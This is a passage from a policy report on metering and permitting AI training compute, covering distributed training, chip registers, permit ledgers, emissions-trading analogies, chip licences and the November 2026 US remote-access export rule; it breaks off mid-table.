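Someone still has to combine the figures from different providers. Avellar and Grunewald think that audits of cloud capacity would probably need a platform for providers to share information. They cite section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets financial institutions share information about suspicious activity. Cloud providers could send such alerts directly to each other, or they could all report to the regulator, which would match the records. Either way, matching depends on the ownership checks, because a developer's totals will not be added together if two providers have it recorded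 under different names.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year. That might be enough to settle an annual account, but the 90-day run above could start in January and finish in April, three months before a July report. A regulator that wanted to be able to stop the run would need totals every week or so.

The combined total also does not show that there was a single run. The developer might have trained three models at 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, all lawfully below the threshold. This difference matters for a licence for large training runs, but not for a tradable allowance. Kryś and colleagues suggest checking how much data each cluster exchanges with outside internet addresses, and which addresses those are, because copies of the same model in different places must share their updates. They expect this to be difficult unless providers pool the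 information. The traffic can also be infrequent. In one run they describe, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ansari adds that workload classifiers become less accurate when training spans several providers.

The law can help where detection is weak. In American banking, splitting a payment to avoid a report is an offence even if the money was earned legally. A permit law could treat deliberately splitting a training run the same way, which would give the companies and employees involved a reason to refuse.

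### How well training works across distant sites

Until recently, dividing a large training run between distant clusters was impractical because the clusters needed fast connections to each other. In the usual method, data parallelism, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the copies combine their updates at every step. Ordinary connections between cities, unlike the links inside a data centre, are too slow for that traffic.

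Newer methods, of which the best known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before synchronising with the others. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often reduce synchronisation intensity by a factor of up to 500. The sites still do about the same amount of arithmetic, so a permit based on the total operations across all of them remains meaningful.

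Large developers already train models across several data centres because it is hard to find enough power for the largest clusters in one place. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published how far apart the data centres were. In a 2025 study, Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with a total draw of 10 gigawatts.

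Evidence for slower links comes from much smaller models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a newer version of the method, introduced in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), was used to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that the model matched the quality of training at a single site on standard tests. Even with 14 trillion tokens of data, a model of that size would take only about 10^24 operations to train, 1 per cent of the Californian threshold. Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had earlier trained models of around 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. Those models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, but Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear how much can be learned from that about the method's potential.

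Nobody appears to have publicly reported a frontier-scale training run over ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that large distributed runs are feasible, but efficiency falls and costs rise steeply as the number of sites grows. A developer that wants to train a frontier model would therefore prefer a few large clusters, and few clouds can supply those. Information sharing among the largest providers would cover the most practical ways to split a run, even if small providers joined later or not at all.

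Matching customers across clouds would also catch many who have innocent reasons for using several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the new method for combining spare capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and for working around outages. When a customer matches across clouds, a regulator should combine the totals, but look for other evidence before suspecting evasion.

### Compute outside rented clouds

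Sharing records between clouds doesn't help with machines that nobody rents out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best available picture of how much frontier compute runs on such machines. It estimates the capacity that five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, a unit based on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column of the table also uses Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its chip ownership data.

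| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own group |

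OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Together they used 2.93 million of the 6.13 million H100-equivalents, or 48 per cent. A meter that covered only rentals from outside companies would therefore have covered about half of these developers' capacity, plus whatever Meta rented. The estimates are rough, and the share could be anywhere from 30 to 64 per cent, depending on where the true values lie within Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges.

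If the rules also made Google measure its own laboratory's use, coverage would rise to 74 per cent. Including Meta and SpaceXAI would cover the rest. The broad definition of a compute provider that Heim and colleagues favour would have this effect, but the additional half would come from companies measuring themselves. A regulator would need an outside auditor or an independent meter at those sites to get evidence comparable to a cloud's commercial records.

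Ownership figures do not measure how much AI compute is rented out, so they can mislead about how much cloud records would cover. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But Meta had no cloud business, and the other four, all large clouds, also use chips for their own products and research. Some of the remaining 29 per cent belongs to smaller clouds such as CoreWeave.

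Organisations other than the frontier laboratories also use much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts OpenAI's share of working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, and finds that the five developers together probably used less than half. A permit regulator could ignore most of the rest, such as chips used to select advertisements, but would have to know that none of it was training an undeclared frontier model.

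The split between rented and owned compute is also changing. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which makes it a cloud provider for part of its fleet. Anthropic, meanwhile, reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. A permit system that began with cloud rentals could lose coverage if other developers also bought their own chips, and it might encourage them to do so.

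The rules could avoid this by attaching the duty to whoever operates the machines rather than whoever legally owns them, since outside investors or a joint venture may own part of a data centre that an AI company runs. In colocation, the tenant would be the operator. The landlord could confirm the tenant's name and electricity use, which would prevent the tenant from leaving an entire hall out of its reports.

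Large clouds also spread their compute across many countries. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the sites of six large clouds in October 2023. They found sites in 39 countries, 30 of which had sites with graphics chips. China had 27 of the 101 sites with such chips and the United States had 22. The count left out private clusters and Google's TPUs. It also could not show how many chips each site held, because clouds treat that number as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed was willing or able to supply it. A regulator would need legal power to demand the figure and, for sites abroad, help from the host government. Heim and colleagues warn that without international adoption, developers could move to countries with weaker oversight.

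Some chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. They expect further work could identify many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. But the chips are probably scattered among many small owners, and a site with a million of them would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to conceal them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach 10^26 operations. Smaller sites are much harder to detect because they look like ordinary commercial buildings from above.

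### Hours missing from a valid log

A cloud provider can also leave work out of its own records, either by accident, when a logging program fails, or deliberately, particularly if the work is its own. The signatures and hashes in the log will not reveal the omission. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each provider compare the total accelerator-hours of a customer's jobs with the hours on that customer's invoices. This check does not cover the provider's internal work, because the provider does not invoice itself.

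A regulator can start from the machines instead. Every installed chip has 24 hours in a day, and the operator should be able to account for all of them:

installed chips × time = logged use + idle time + maintenance + unexplained time

If the records are complete, the last term is zero. Accountants use the same method when they compare a warehouse's stock with its deliveries and sales. The table applies this method to an imagined site with 10,000 H100s over 30 days.

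| Category | Chip-hours | Share of total | Evidence to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 7,200,000 | 100% | Chip register and inspections |
| Logged use | 5,760,000 | 80% | Bills, job records and counters |
| Idle time | 720,000 | 10% | Power and network readings |
| Maintenance | 288,000 | 4% | Repair and replacement records |
| Unexplained | 432,000 | 6% | None so far |

The unexplained hours equal 600 chips running all month, and how they are spread across the chips would help explain them. If every chip has a gap of about an hour and a half a day, the likely cause is a routine event such as restarting the machines between jobs. If the same 600 neighbouring chips are missing from the log all month, someone may have used them as a separate cluster, and an inspector should look at that part of the building first. The second pattern can also have an innocent cause, because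 new chips may take weeks to install after delivery.

The regulator should also test the table's other rows, since an operator could hide work by recording it as idle time or maintenance. Power readings would help to test the idle time. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1,275 watts of server power per H100, the whole site would draw about 13 megawatts at full load, and 600 chips would draw 0.8 megawatts. On a meter for the entire building, 0.8 megawatts might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in load, but meters on each row of machines would show it. The table's 4 per cent for maintenance is equivalent to 400 chips out of service all month. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year found at the American supercomputing centre, the site would replace about four chips a month, so the operator would need to show what else had kept so many out of use.

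The check depends on a complete list of installed chips. If an operator leaves out 500 chips and all the computation they did, the equation still balances. Avellar and Grunewald note that American export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many are at a site today, and that general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Foreign data centres in a special American approval programme already have to keep such logs and report twice a year. A permit system could extend that duty and require a new entry whenever an operator sells, moves or scraps a chip.

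An operator might also count the same chips at two sites by moving them before each inspection. A regulator could prevent this by having every registered chip attest within the same hour. To find chips that were never registered, it would still have to compare the register with manufacturers' sales and the site's electricity use. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections, which checked only what governments declared, missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later drew on a much broader range of information about each country.

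### Evidence that a run did not happen

A permit regulator may need to establish a negative: that a developer with no training permit did not train a model above the threshold. No single log can show this, but the balance check can set a limit on what anyone could have done in the missing hours. At the H100's peak 8-bit rate, the 6 per cent gap has a ceiling over a full year of:

10,000 × 0.06 × (1,979 × 10^12) × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

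This is below the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator could rule out a run of that size in the unexplained hours, but not one above the European threshold of 10^25. If the regulator cannot verify that the idle and maintenance hours were genuine, 20 per cent of the site's time is in doubt and the ceiling rises to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. For the hours in the log, the regulator would still depend on the workload classification.

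Gaps in records add up across sites, as they do across clouds. Three such sites, each with 6 per cent of its hours unexplained, could together have performed up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in those hours. The regulator therefore has to add up the unexplained hours at all sites that might have worked together, and ask operators with many chips for more precise records. Across the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, a 6 per cent gap would equal about 370,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in roughly eight days at 40 per cent utilisation.

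An operator can reduce the doubt by disconnecting chips it does not need. Koopmanschap and Barten list verified power-off as one measure for cases where inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing. A chip without power has no workload to classify, but someone has to confirm that it stays disconnected.

The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could eventually supply stronger evidence. Their guarantee processors would let an operator show that a particular set of devices had never trained a model above a given threshold, without revealing what the devices had done. The proof would cover only those devices, so the regulator would still need a complete register of the others.

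## Charging measured compute against a permit

A regulator with accepted readings from every cloud and site still has to subtract them from the permit early enough to affect the training run. No regulator appears to keep a running account of training compute in this way. Such an account could work much like a hotel's hold on a guest's credit card. The hotel blocks an estimated amount at check-in, adds up the actual charges during the stay and releases the rest at check-out.

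### The permit account

For the developer with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the account could run in six steps:

1. Check the permit. Before assigning any accelerators, the cloud looks up the permit number in the regulator's ledger and sees the balance, the expiry date and the uses the permit covers.
2. Reserve an amount. The ledger blocks an estimate of what the job will need, so the developer cannot promise the same balance to a second cloud.
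3. Deduct readings. The cloud sends signed readings at fixed intervals, and the regulator subtracts them.
4. Warn. The ledger alerts the developer, the cloud and the regulator when use passes set fractions of the permit.
5. Settle. After the run, the developer and the cloud compare their counts, an auditor resolves the differences, and the regulator fixes the final charge.
6. Release the remainder. The developer keeps what is left for another run, returns it or, under a tradable scheme, sells it.

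Choosing how much to reserve is hard. In 60 days the developer's 16,384 H100s could perform at most 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, more than three times the permit. A cloud provider that reserved this maximum would turn away an honest developer whose job needed only 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider would do better to reserve the expected amount and increase the reservation as the run continues, if the permit's balance allows.

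Between readings, nobody knows exactly how much of the permit is left. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster uses about 8 per cent of the permit in a week and about 1 per cent in a day, so weekly readings could let a large overrun pass unnoticed. To rule out any overrun, the regulator would have to halt the run while the balance still covered one more interval at full speed. With daily readings, it would have to reserve 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5.6 per cent of the permit, if the chips might switch to 8-bit arithmetic.

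### A worked account

At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster's daily use is:

16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The permit therefore lasts about 89 days. Some proposals would also apply a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the charge for each operation according to how dangerous the work seems. With a multiplier of 1.25, for example, the permit would cover only 4 × 10^25 operations and last about 71 days.

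| Days of training | Measured total (FLOP) | Balance without multiplier | Balance with multiplier of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.68 × 10^25 | 3.32 × 10^25 | 2.90 × 10^25 |
| 60 | 3.36 × 10^25 | 1.64 × 10^25 | 0.80 × 10^25 |
| 71 | 3.98 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 0.03 × 10^25 |
| 89 | 4.98 × 10^25 | 0.02 × 10^25 | None |

If the meter reads 10 per cent low, the ledger shows 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the chips have performed 5.56 × 10^25. Without the multiplier, the run could exceed the permit by about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, equal to ten more days of training. With the multiplier, the run would end at about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the permit's face value but 11 per cent above the intended limit.

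The same error does more damage when the developer can sell its unused allowance. Suppose a run ends with 4.5 × 10^25 on the ledger and the developer sells the remaining 0.5 × 10^25 to a competitor. If the meter read 10 per cent low, the true total was 5 × 10^25, and the developer has sold an allowance it had already used. A regulator could prevent this by freezing part of the unused allowance until settlement.

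Warnings are the easiest part of the account to introduce, because the cloud can base them on accumulated chip-hours, as the 2023 KYC scheme proposed. If warnings were set at 50, 80 and 95 per cent of the permit, the developer in the example would receive them from the regulator after about 45, 71 and 85 days.

Those dates assume that utilisation stays at 40 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, the permit runs out after 71 days, when a chip-hour count would still show a fifth of it remaining. Chip-hours are good enough for an early warning, but later warnings need counter readings.

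### Biased and missing readings

Emissions-trading programmes have charged companies on the basis of imperfect meter readings for decades. Power stations in American programmes measure sulphur dioxide with chimney monitors that sometimes fail. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's monitoring rules, known as Part 75, an operator must enter a substitute value for each missing hour rather than leave it blank or count it as zero. The value becomes less favourable to the operator as the gap gets longer and the monitor's record gets worse. For a short gap in a reliable record, the operator enters the average of the hours before and after. With a poor record, it must enter the highest of its recent readings, and with a very poor one, the maximum the plant could emit.

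A compute regulator could copy this for a day on which the counters sent nothing:

- With a good record and a short gap, the charge is the usual 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP.
- With a poor record, the charge is the highest recent day. If utilisation once reached 50 per cent, that is 7.0 × 10^23.
- With a very poor record, the charge is the cluster's 8-bit maximum of 2.8 × 10^24, five times the usual amount.

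An engineer who paused the monitoring for an hour to find a fault would lose nothing. A developer who kept switching it off would soon be charged more than the hidden work could be worth, because the chips cannot exceed their maximum computing rate. But the rule does not address unregistered clusters.

Part 75 also deals with monitors that consistently read low. Testers compare each monitor with a reference method, and if the monitor fails a test for low bias, the operator has to multiply its later readings by a correction factor. A compute meter that read 10 per cent low would need a factor of about 1.11. The reference for a compute meter could be a set of matrix multiplications of known size, like those Nvidia's researchers used to test their formula. Inspectors would have to run them without notice, since an operator who knew the timing could correct the meter just for the test.

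The European Union's carbon market limits measurement uncertainty more strictly for large emitters than for small ones. For the quantity of fuel burned, the limits range from 7.5 per cent down to 1.5 per cent. An accredited verifier checks each operator's annual report before the operator hands over its allowances. The AI Act's compute guidance, by contrast, allows developers an error of 30 per cent. Even the counters, which differed from developers' own figures by around 10 per cent on large jobs, would not meet the loosest fuel limit. That margin could still work for a licence with a single threshold, but in a market each percentage point of error on this permit amounts to 5 × 10^23 FLOP of compute that has a market value.

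### Stop, pause or fine

When the balance reaches zero, the cloud provider can stop the job, pause it after saving a copy of the model, or let it finish while the regulator imposes a penalty. The technology for stopping a job already exists. Cloud providers routinely suspend accounts, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates data-centre-level restrictions as highly ready, meaning they face no technological hurdles.

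Stopping the run immediately enforces the limit most exactly. The developer loses any work done since the cluster last saved the model, which is only 0.05 per cent of the permit if it saves every hour. The larger risk is a mistaken stop. A meter that read 10 per cent high would end a lawful run after 81 days instead of 89, perhaps leaving the developer with an unfinished model.

A pause gives both sides time to check the figures. The developer saves the model and either waits while the regulator reviews the readings or, if the scheme permits trading, buys more allowance. Someone has to pay for the idle cluster, about 393,000 chip-hours a day. The pause also stops only the machines, so the developer could copy the saved model elsewhere and continue training it there, or use it as it is if it is already good enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a possible remedy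 called model locking, in which chips encrypt the model's parameters during training and nobody can deploy the model elsewhere until an outside body releases the key. This would require changes to the chips, and the paper cites an estimate of one to five years for the research.

A penalty lets the training run continue, which suits small overruns and cases where the meter may be wrong. The European carbon market charges operators €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of emissions they fail to cover, and they still have to hand over the missing allowances. A compute regulator could similarly deduct the overrun from the developer's next permit. But the developer keeps the model, and an extra month of training may be worth far more than the fine. A fixed fine could also become cheap relative to compute within months. In May 2026, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported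 that the hourly rent of Nvidia's Blackwell chip had doubled since February. Two large exchanges plan futures contracts on computing time, and a regulator could tie its fines to those prices, although they would be prices for compute itself, not for permission to use it.

A sensible rule would combine all three. It would deduct an overrun from the next permit if it fell within the meter's known margin of error, require a pause for a larger overrun, and require an immediate stop if there were evidence of deliberate evasion.

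Unlike a training run, a deployed service has no saved copy from which everyone can resume after a stop. Users' requests fail, including those from businesses that have built the model into their own products, and these customers had no say in how the developer used its permit. Instead of stopping the service, a regulator could bar new customers, limit the number of requests or require a switch to a smaller model, with enough notice for users to make other arrangements.

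If the developer exceeded a training permit, the regulator could also stop the training and let the cluster serve existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes a policy based on this idea. Developers would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 per cent, on serving outside customers, and perhaps another 25 per cent on safety research with published results. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares. On a cluster of 16,384 chips, this would leave about 820 for developing more capable models, and the developer would still earn revenue from customers.

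The boundary between serving and training would need constant policing. A developer could have an outside company generate training data on the "customer" side and send it back, so the proposal would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. It would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to enforce both bans.

### Risk-weighted training permits

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes a market in training compute. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then issue tradable permits for them under a cap. Independent evaluations would set each developer's risk multiplier, so a company with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. The aim is to give companies a financial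 reason to invest in safety.

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, but its size matters. A developer that persuaded the evaluators to lower its multiplier from 1.25 to 1 would gain 10^25 FLOP on the imagined permit, almost twice what it would gain from a meter that read 10 per cent low. Companies might therefore put more effort into influencing evaluations than into falsifying meters. Multipliers below 1 would also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, together they could perform 25 per cent more operations than their permits nominally allow. The regulator would cap risk-weighted compute, while the physical total would depend on the evaluators' judgements.

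The multiplier might also have to change during a run, because nobody can fully evaluate a model before it exists. Suppose the developer starts with a multiplier of 1, and an evaluation on day 60 raises it to 1.25. If the increase applies only to later work, the permit lasts until about day 83. If it applies to the whole run, the permit lasts until about day 71. Charging the whole run fits the purpose better, since the danger comes from the finished model, but the developer could not have planned for it.

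Christoph is optimistic about measurement. He argues that clouds already track use to the GPU-hour and that outsiders can verify compute much as they measure smokestack emissions. But a GPU-hour is a unit of time, so the market would need counter readings as well as bills.

Christoph would enforce the permits with random audits and escalating penalties instead of monitoring every run as it happens. The penalty has to make up for the runs nobody audits, so if auditors examined one run in five and caught every violation in it, the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain from cheating. They would miss some violations, because a developer that hid 5 per cent of its compute would be within the meter's ordinary error. Audits are therefore better suited to finding an undeclared cluster than to checking exactly how much of a permit a developer has used. Christoph lists among the unsolved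 design problems that developers could split runs to stay below thresholds and that governments could use the monitoring to surveil private innovation.

### A cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a market for deployment only. They fear that a limit on training would harm research, and their aim is to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. Each year a public body would give the larger AI companies free allowances for serving consumers, which the companies could use, sell or save. A company that used more than it held would pay a heavy penalty. The allocation follows a formula common in carbon markets:

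allowances (A) = past output (O) × benchmark (B) × assistance factor (C)

Output is the number of operations the company has been using, the benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs for each operation, and the assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise particular companies. If the company's own power use per operation is E, it can perform:

F = A ÷ E

The paper expresses these quantities in watts, which measure power at a given moment. An annual account would need energy, so this example uses joules. Suppose a company performed 10^27 operations last year, the benchmark is 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the assistance factor is 1. The company receives allowances for 3 × 10^15 joules, or about 830 gigawatt-hours. If it needs only 2.4 picojoules per operation, it can perform 1.25 × 10^27 operations, or sell a fifth of its allowances and still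 perform 10^27. If it needs 3.75 picojoules, it has to buy more allowances, become more efficient or cut back to 0.8 × 10^27 operations.

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that the scheme reduces computation. In their model, each operation costs a company an amount *a*, and extra operations improve the result by less and less, at a rate set by a number *k*. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is:

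x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

When allowances trade at a price *b* per operation, it becomes:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

The second figure is always lower. If *k* is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the operation itself, use falls by 29 per cent. The size of the company's allocation does not affect the result, because even a company with spare allowances gives up the chance to sell each one it uses.

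The proof covers a single year and treats the allocation as fixed. But under the formula, this year's operations help set a later year's allowances, so a company that uses more compute now recovers part of the permit price later. Total allowances can also grow as companies grow, unless the regulator keeps lowering the benchmark or the assistance factors. The scheme is therefore more reliable at rewarding efficiency than at limiting total computation.

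It also changes who benefits from a meter error. A company gains from a high reading in the years that set its allocation and from a low reading afterwards. The regulator would need to use the same meter throughout and correct past allocations whenever it recalibrated the meter.

Bornstein and Bedi's market needs a count of operations, a reading of energy use and a way to separate consumer inference from everything else, but they do not set out a procedure for measurement or verification. Because their market exempts training, a developer would want to classify ambiguous work, such as generating synthetic data, as training, while under Christoph's scheme it would want to classify the same work as deployment. A government that adopted both schemes would need to draw the line between training and deployment in the same place for each, or some work would count under neither.

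Their figure for the H100's maximum 16-bit rate, 133.8 teraFLOP/s, leaves out the tensor cores, which do most AI work. With the tensor cores, the rate is 989 teraFLOP/s. A regulator who put the lower figure into the usual formula would record about one-seventh of the operations.

### Limits of the carbon comparison

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever its source, but the danger from a given number of operations varies. A million small jobs may pose less danger than one large training run that uses the same total. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and relies on the risk multiplier to correct for this, but the multiplier brings back the subjective judgements that a physical measure was supposed to avoid.

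A carbon regulator can also offset a power station's excess emissions by lowering its allowance the next year. But a developer that exceeds its compute permit may have trained a model it would otherwise not have had for months, and reducing its compute use the next year does not remove that model.

The right cap is also harder to set. Europe's carbon market issued too many permits at first, and prices crashed before regulators tightened the cap. Ansari notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a forecast that was wrong by half a year would leave the cap at twice or half the intended level. There are also few main developers, and if five companies held most of the permits, each might have a reason to hoard them just to slow down a rival.

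A cap on capacity would remove the need for a meter. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which governments would auction tradable permits to build compute and share the revenue among citizens. According to the paper, evasion should be harder than with a tax on existing machines, because companies would pay before they built anything. But the regulator would have no control over how the chips were later used.

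### Licences that chips read

A permit account depends on a cloud or some other host to cut off the machines, but the chip could instead enforce the limit itself. Under what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, the regulator issues a signed digital file that lets one chip do a stated amount of work. A meter on the chip counts down the allowance, and when it runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator loads a new licence. In a RAND version that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar system, On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock processor features.

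The chip checks the regulator's signature on each licence with a key in memory that nobody can alter, so an operator cannot write its own licence. Each new licence has a higher number than the last, which lets the chip recognise and reject old ones. Each licence also names a single chip, so an operator cannot load it onto two.

The permit for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, divided equally among 16,384 chips, gives each chip about 3.05 × 10^21 FLOP. The regulator would probably issue this in smaller amounts so that it could refuse a renewal. With weekly licences, an 89-day run would need 13 rounds and about 213,000 licence files. The chips in a training run depend on each other's results at every step, so one chip that used up its licence early could hold up the whole cluster. When a chip failed, the regulator would also have to cancel the unused part of its licence and issue a new one for the replacement.

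O'Gara and colleagues report an argument by James Petrie for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. But a chip's clock also runs while its tensor cores wait for data, so a cycle count tracks running time more closely than it tracks operations. The regulator would have to issue each chip about 1.4 × 10^16 cycles to cover 89 days. A developer that raised its utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent would get a quarter more training from the same licence.

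Chip-read licences would work in a developer's own data centre, where no outside cloud provider can cut off the machines. They would work even without an internet connection, since someone could deliver the licence file by hand. They would not distinguish training from deployment, so both would draw on the same allowance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could also split a large run among many chips, each staying within its own limit. To prevent this, the regulator would have to deduct every licence from the same permit account and refuse to license more compute than the balance.

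The paper estimates that manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update within about a year, but rates that version's resistance to tampering as low. Sealed hardware would be more secure but take several years. Either version would let whoever issues the licences switch off computing in other countries, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. Some researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before a chip is disabled, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

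## The US remote access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence to equip or run a data centre abroad that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power on advanced American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, introduced the requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule took effect as soon as it was issued and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

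The rule targets chip rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but it appeared they could rent time on them elsewhere. Data centres were built in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to meet the demand, and these countries became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

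### Who needs a licence

The rule restricts access for companies if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), there are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted.

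A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the export-control measure of a chip's capacity. The bureau decides each application on its merits.

The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia lawfully imported its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chips stay in the same building under the same operator. The operator then needs the licence, whether or not it had any part in the original import. According to WilmerHale's *US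 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule makes no exception for data centres that American companies run. This makes the operator the metering point, because only it can see how its customers' use changes from month to month.

The bureau's summary refers to overseas data centres, and the licence covers chips that leave the United States or change use abroad. The rule therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents machines inside the United States.

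A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau detailed product reports every month. Those reports could help build the register of chips that a permit regulator would need, though like other export records they list only deliveries. Malaysia may add its own check. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

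### What 12 million units amounts to

An H100's TPP is its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second times the bit length: 989 × 16, or 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

In practice, an operator would cross the threshold with 760 chips, or 95 machines of eight chips each. The imagined rental of 16,384 H100s comes to 259 million units, more than 21 times the threshold.

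At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would perform in a year:

760 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for models with systemic risk. The same cluster would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Under this limit, a restricted company without a licence can't quickly train a frontier model at one data centre, but it can still train smaller models or run existing ones.

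The rule limits the computing capacity a customer can rent, not the total operations it runs. A customer with 700 H100s therefore stays under the threshold however long the rental lasts, although at 40 per cent utilisation it would pass 10^25 operations in about 14 months.

In return, the operator does not have to deal with utilisation and number format, the two largest uncertainties in counting operations. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the records that suppliers must keep cover the data centre's checks on its customers. The rule appears to require neither a count of operations nor an attestation log, so the bureau would rely on ordinary business records.

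WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and says an earlier rule, which never took full effect, let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts that earlier allowance at 26.9 million units a year for each recipient, which is about 1,700 H100s. The earlier rule limited new deliveries in a year, so a recipient could have built up 5,100 H100s in three years, whereas the new one limits how much restricted companies can access at any one time. The new threshold also stays fixed as chips improve, so an operator using chips with two and a half times the H100's TPP would cross it at about 300 chips.

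### Adding up the customers

Imagine an operator in Malaysia with 4,000 H100s. Four of its customers have some connection to China:

| Customer | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | 400 | 6.3 million |
| Company with headquarters in Shenzhen | 250 | 4.0 million |
| Singapore start-up training a model for a Shanghai bank | 150 | 2.4 million |
| Chinese retailer, for product recommendations only | 300 | 4.7 million |

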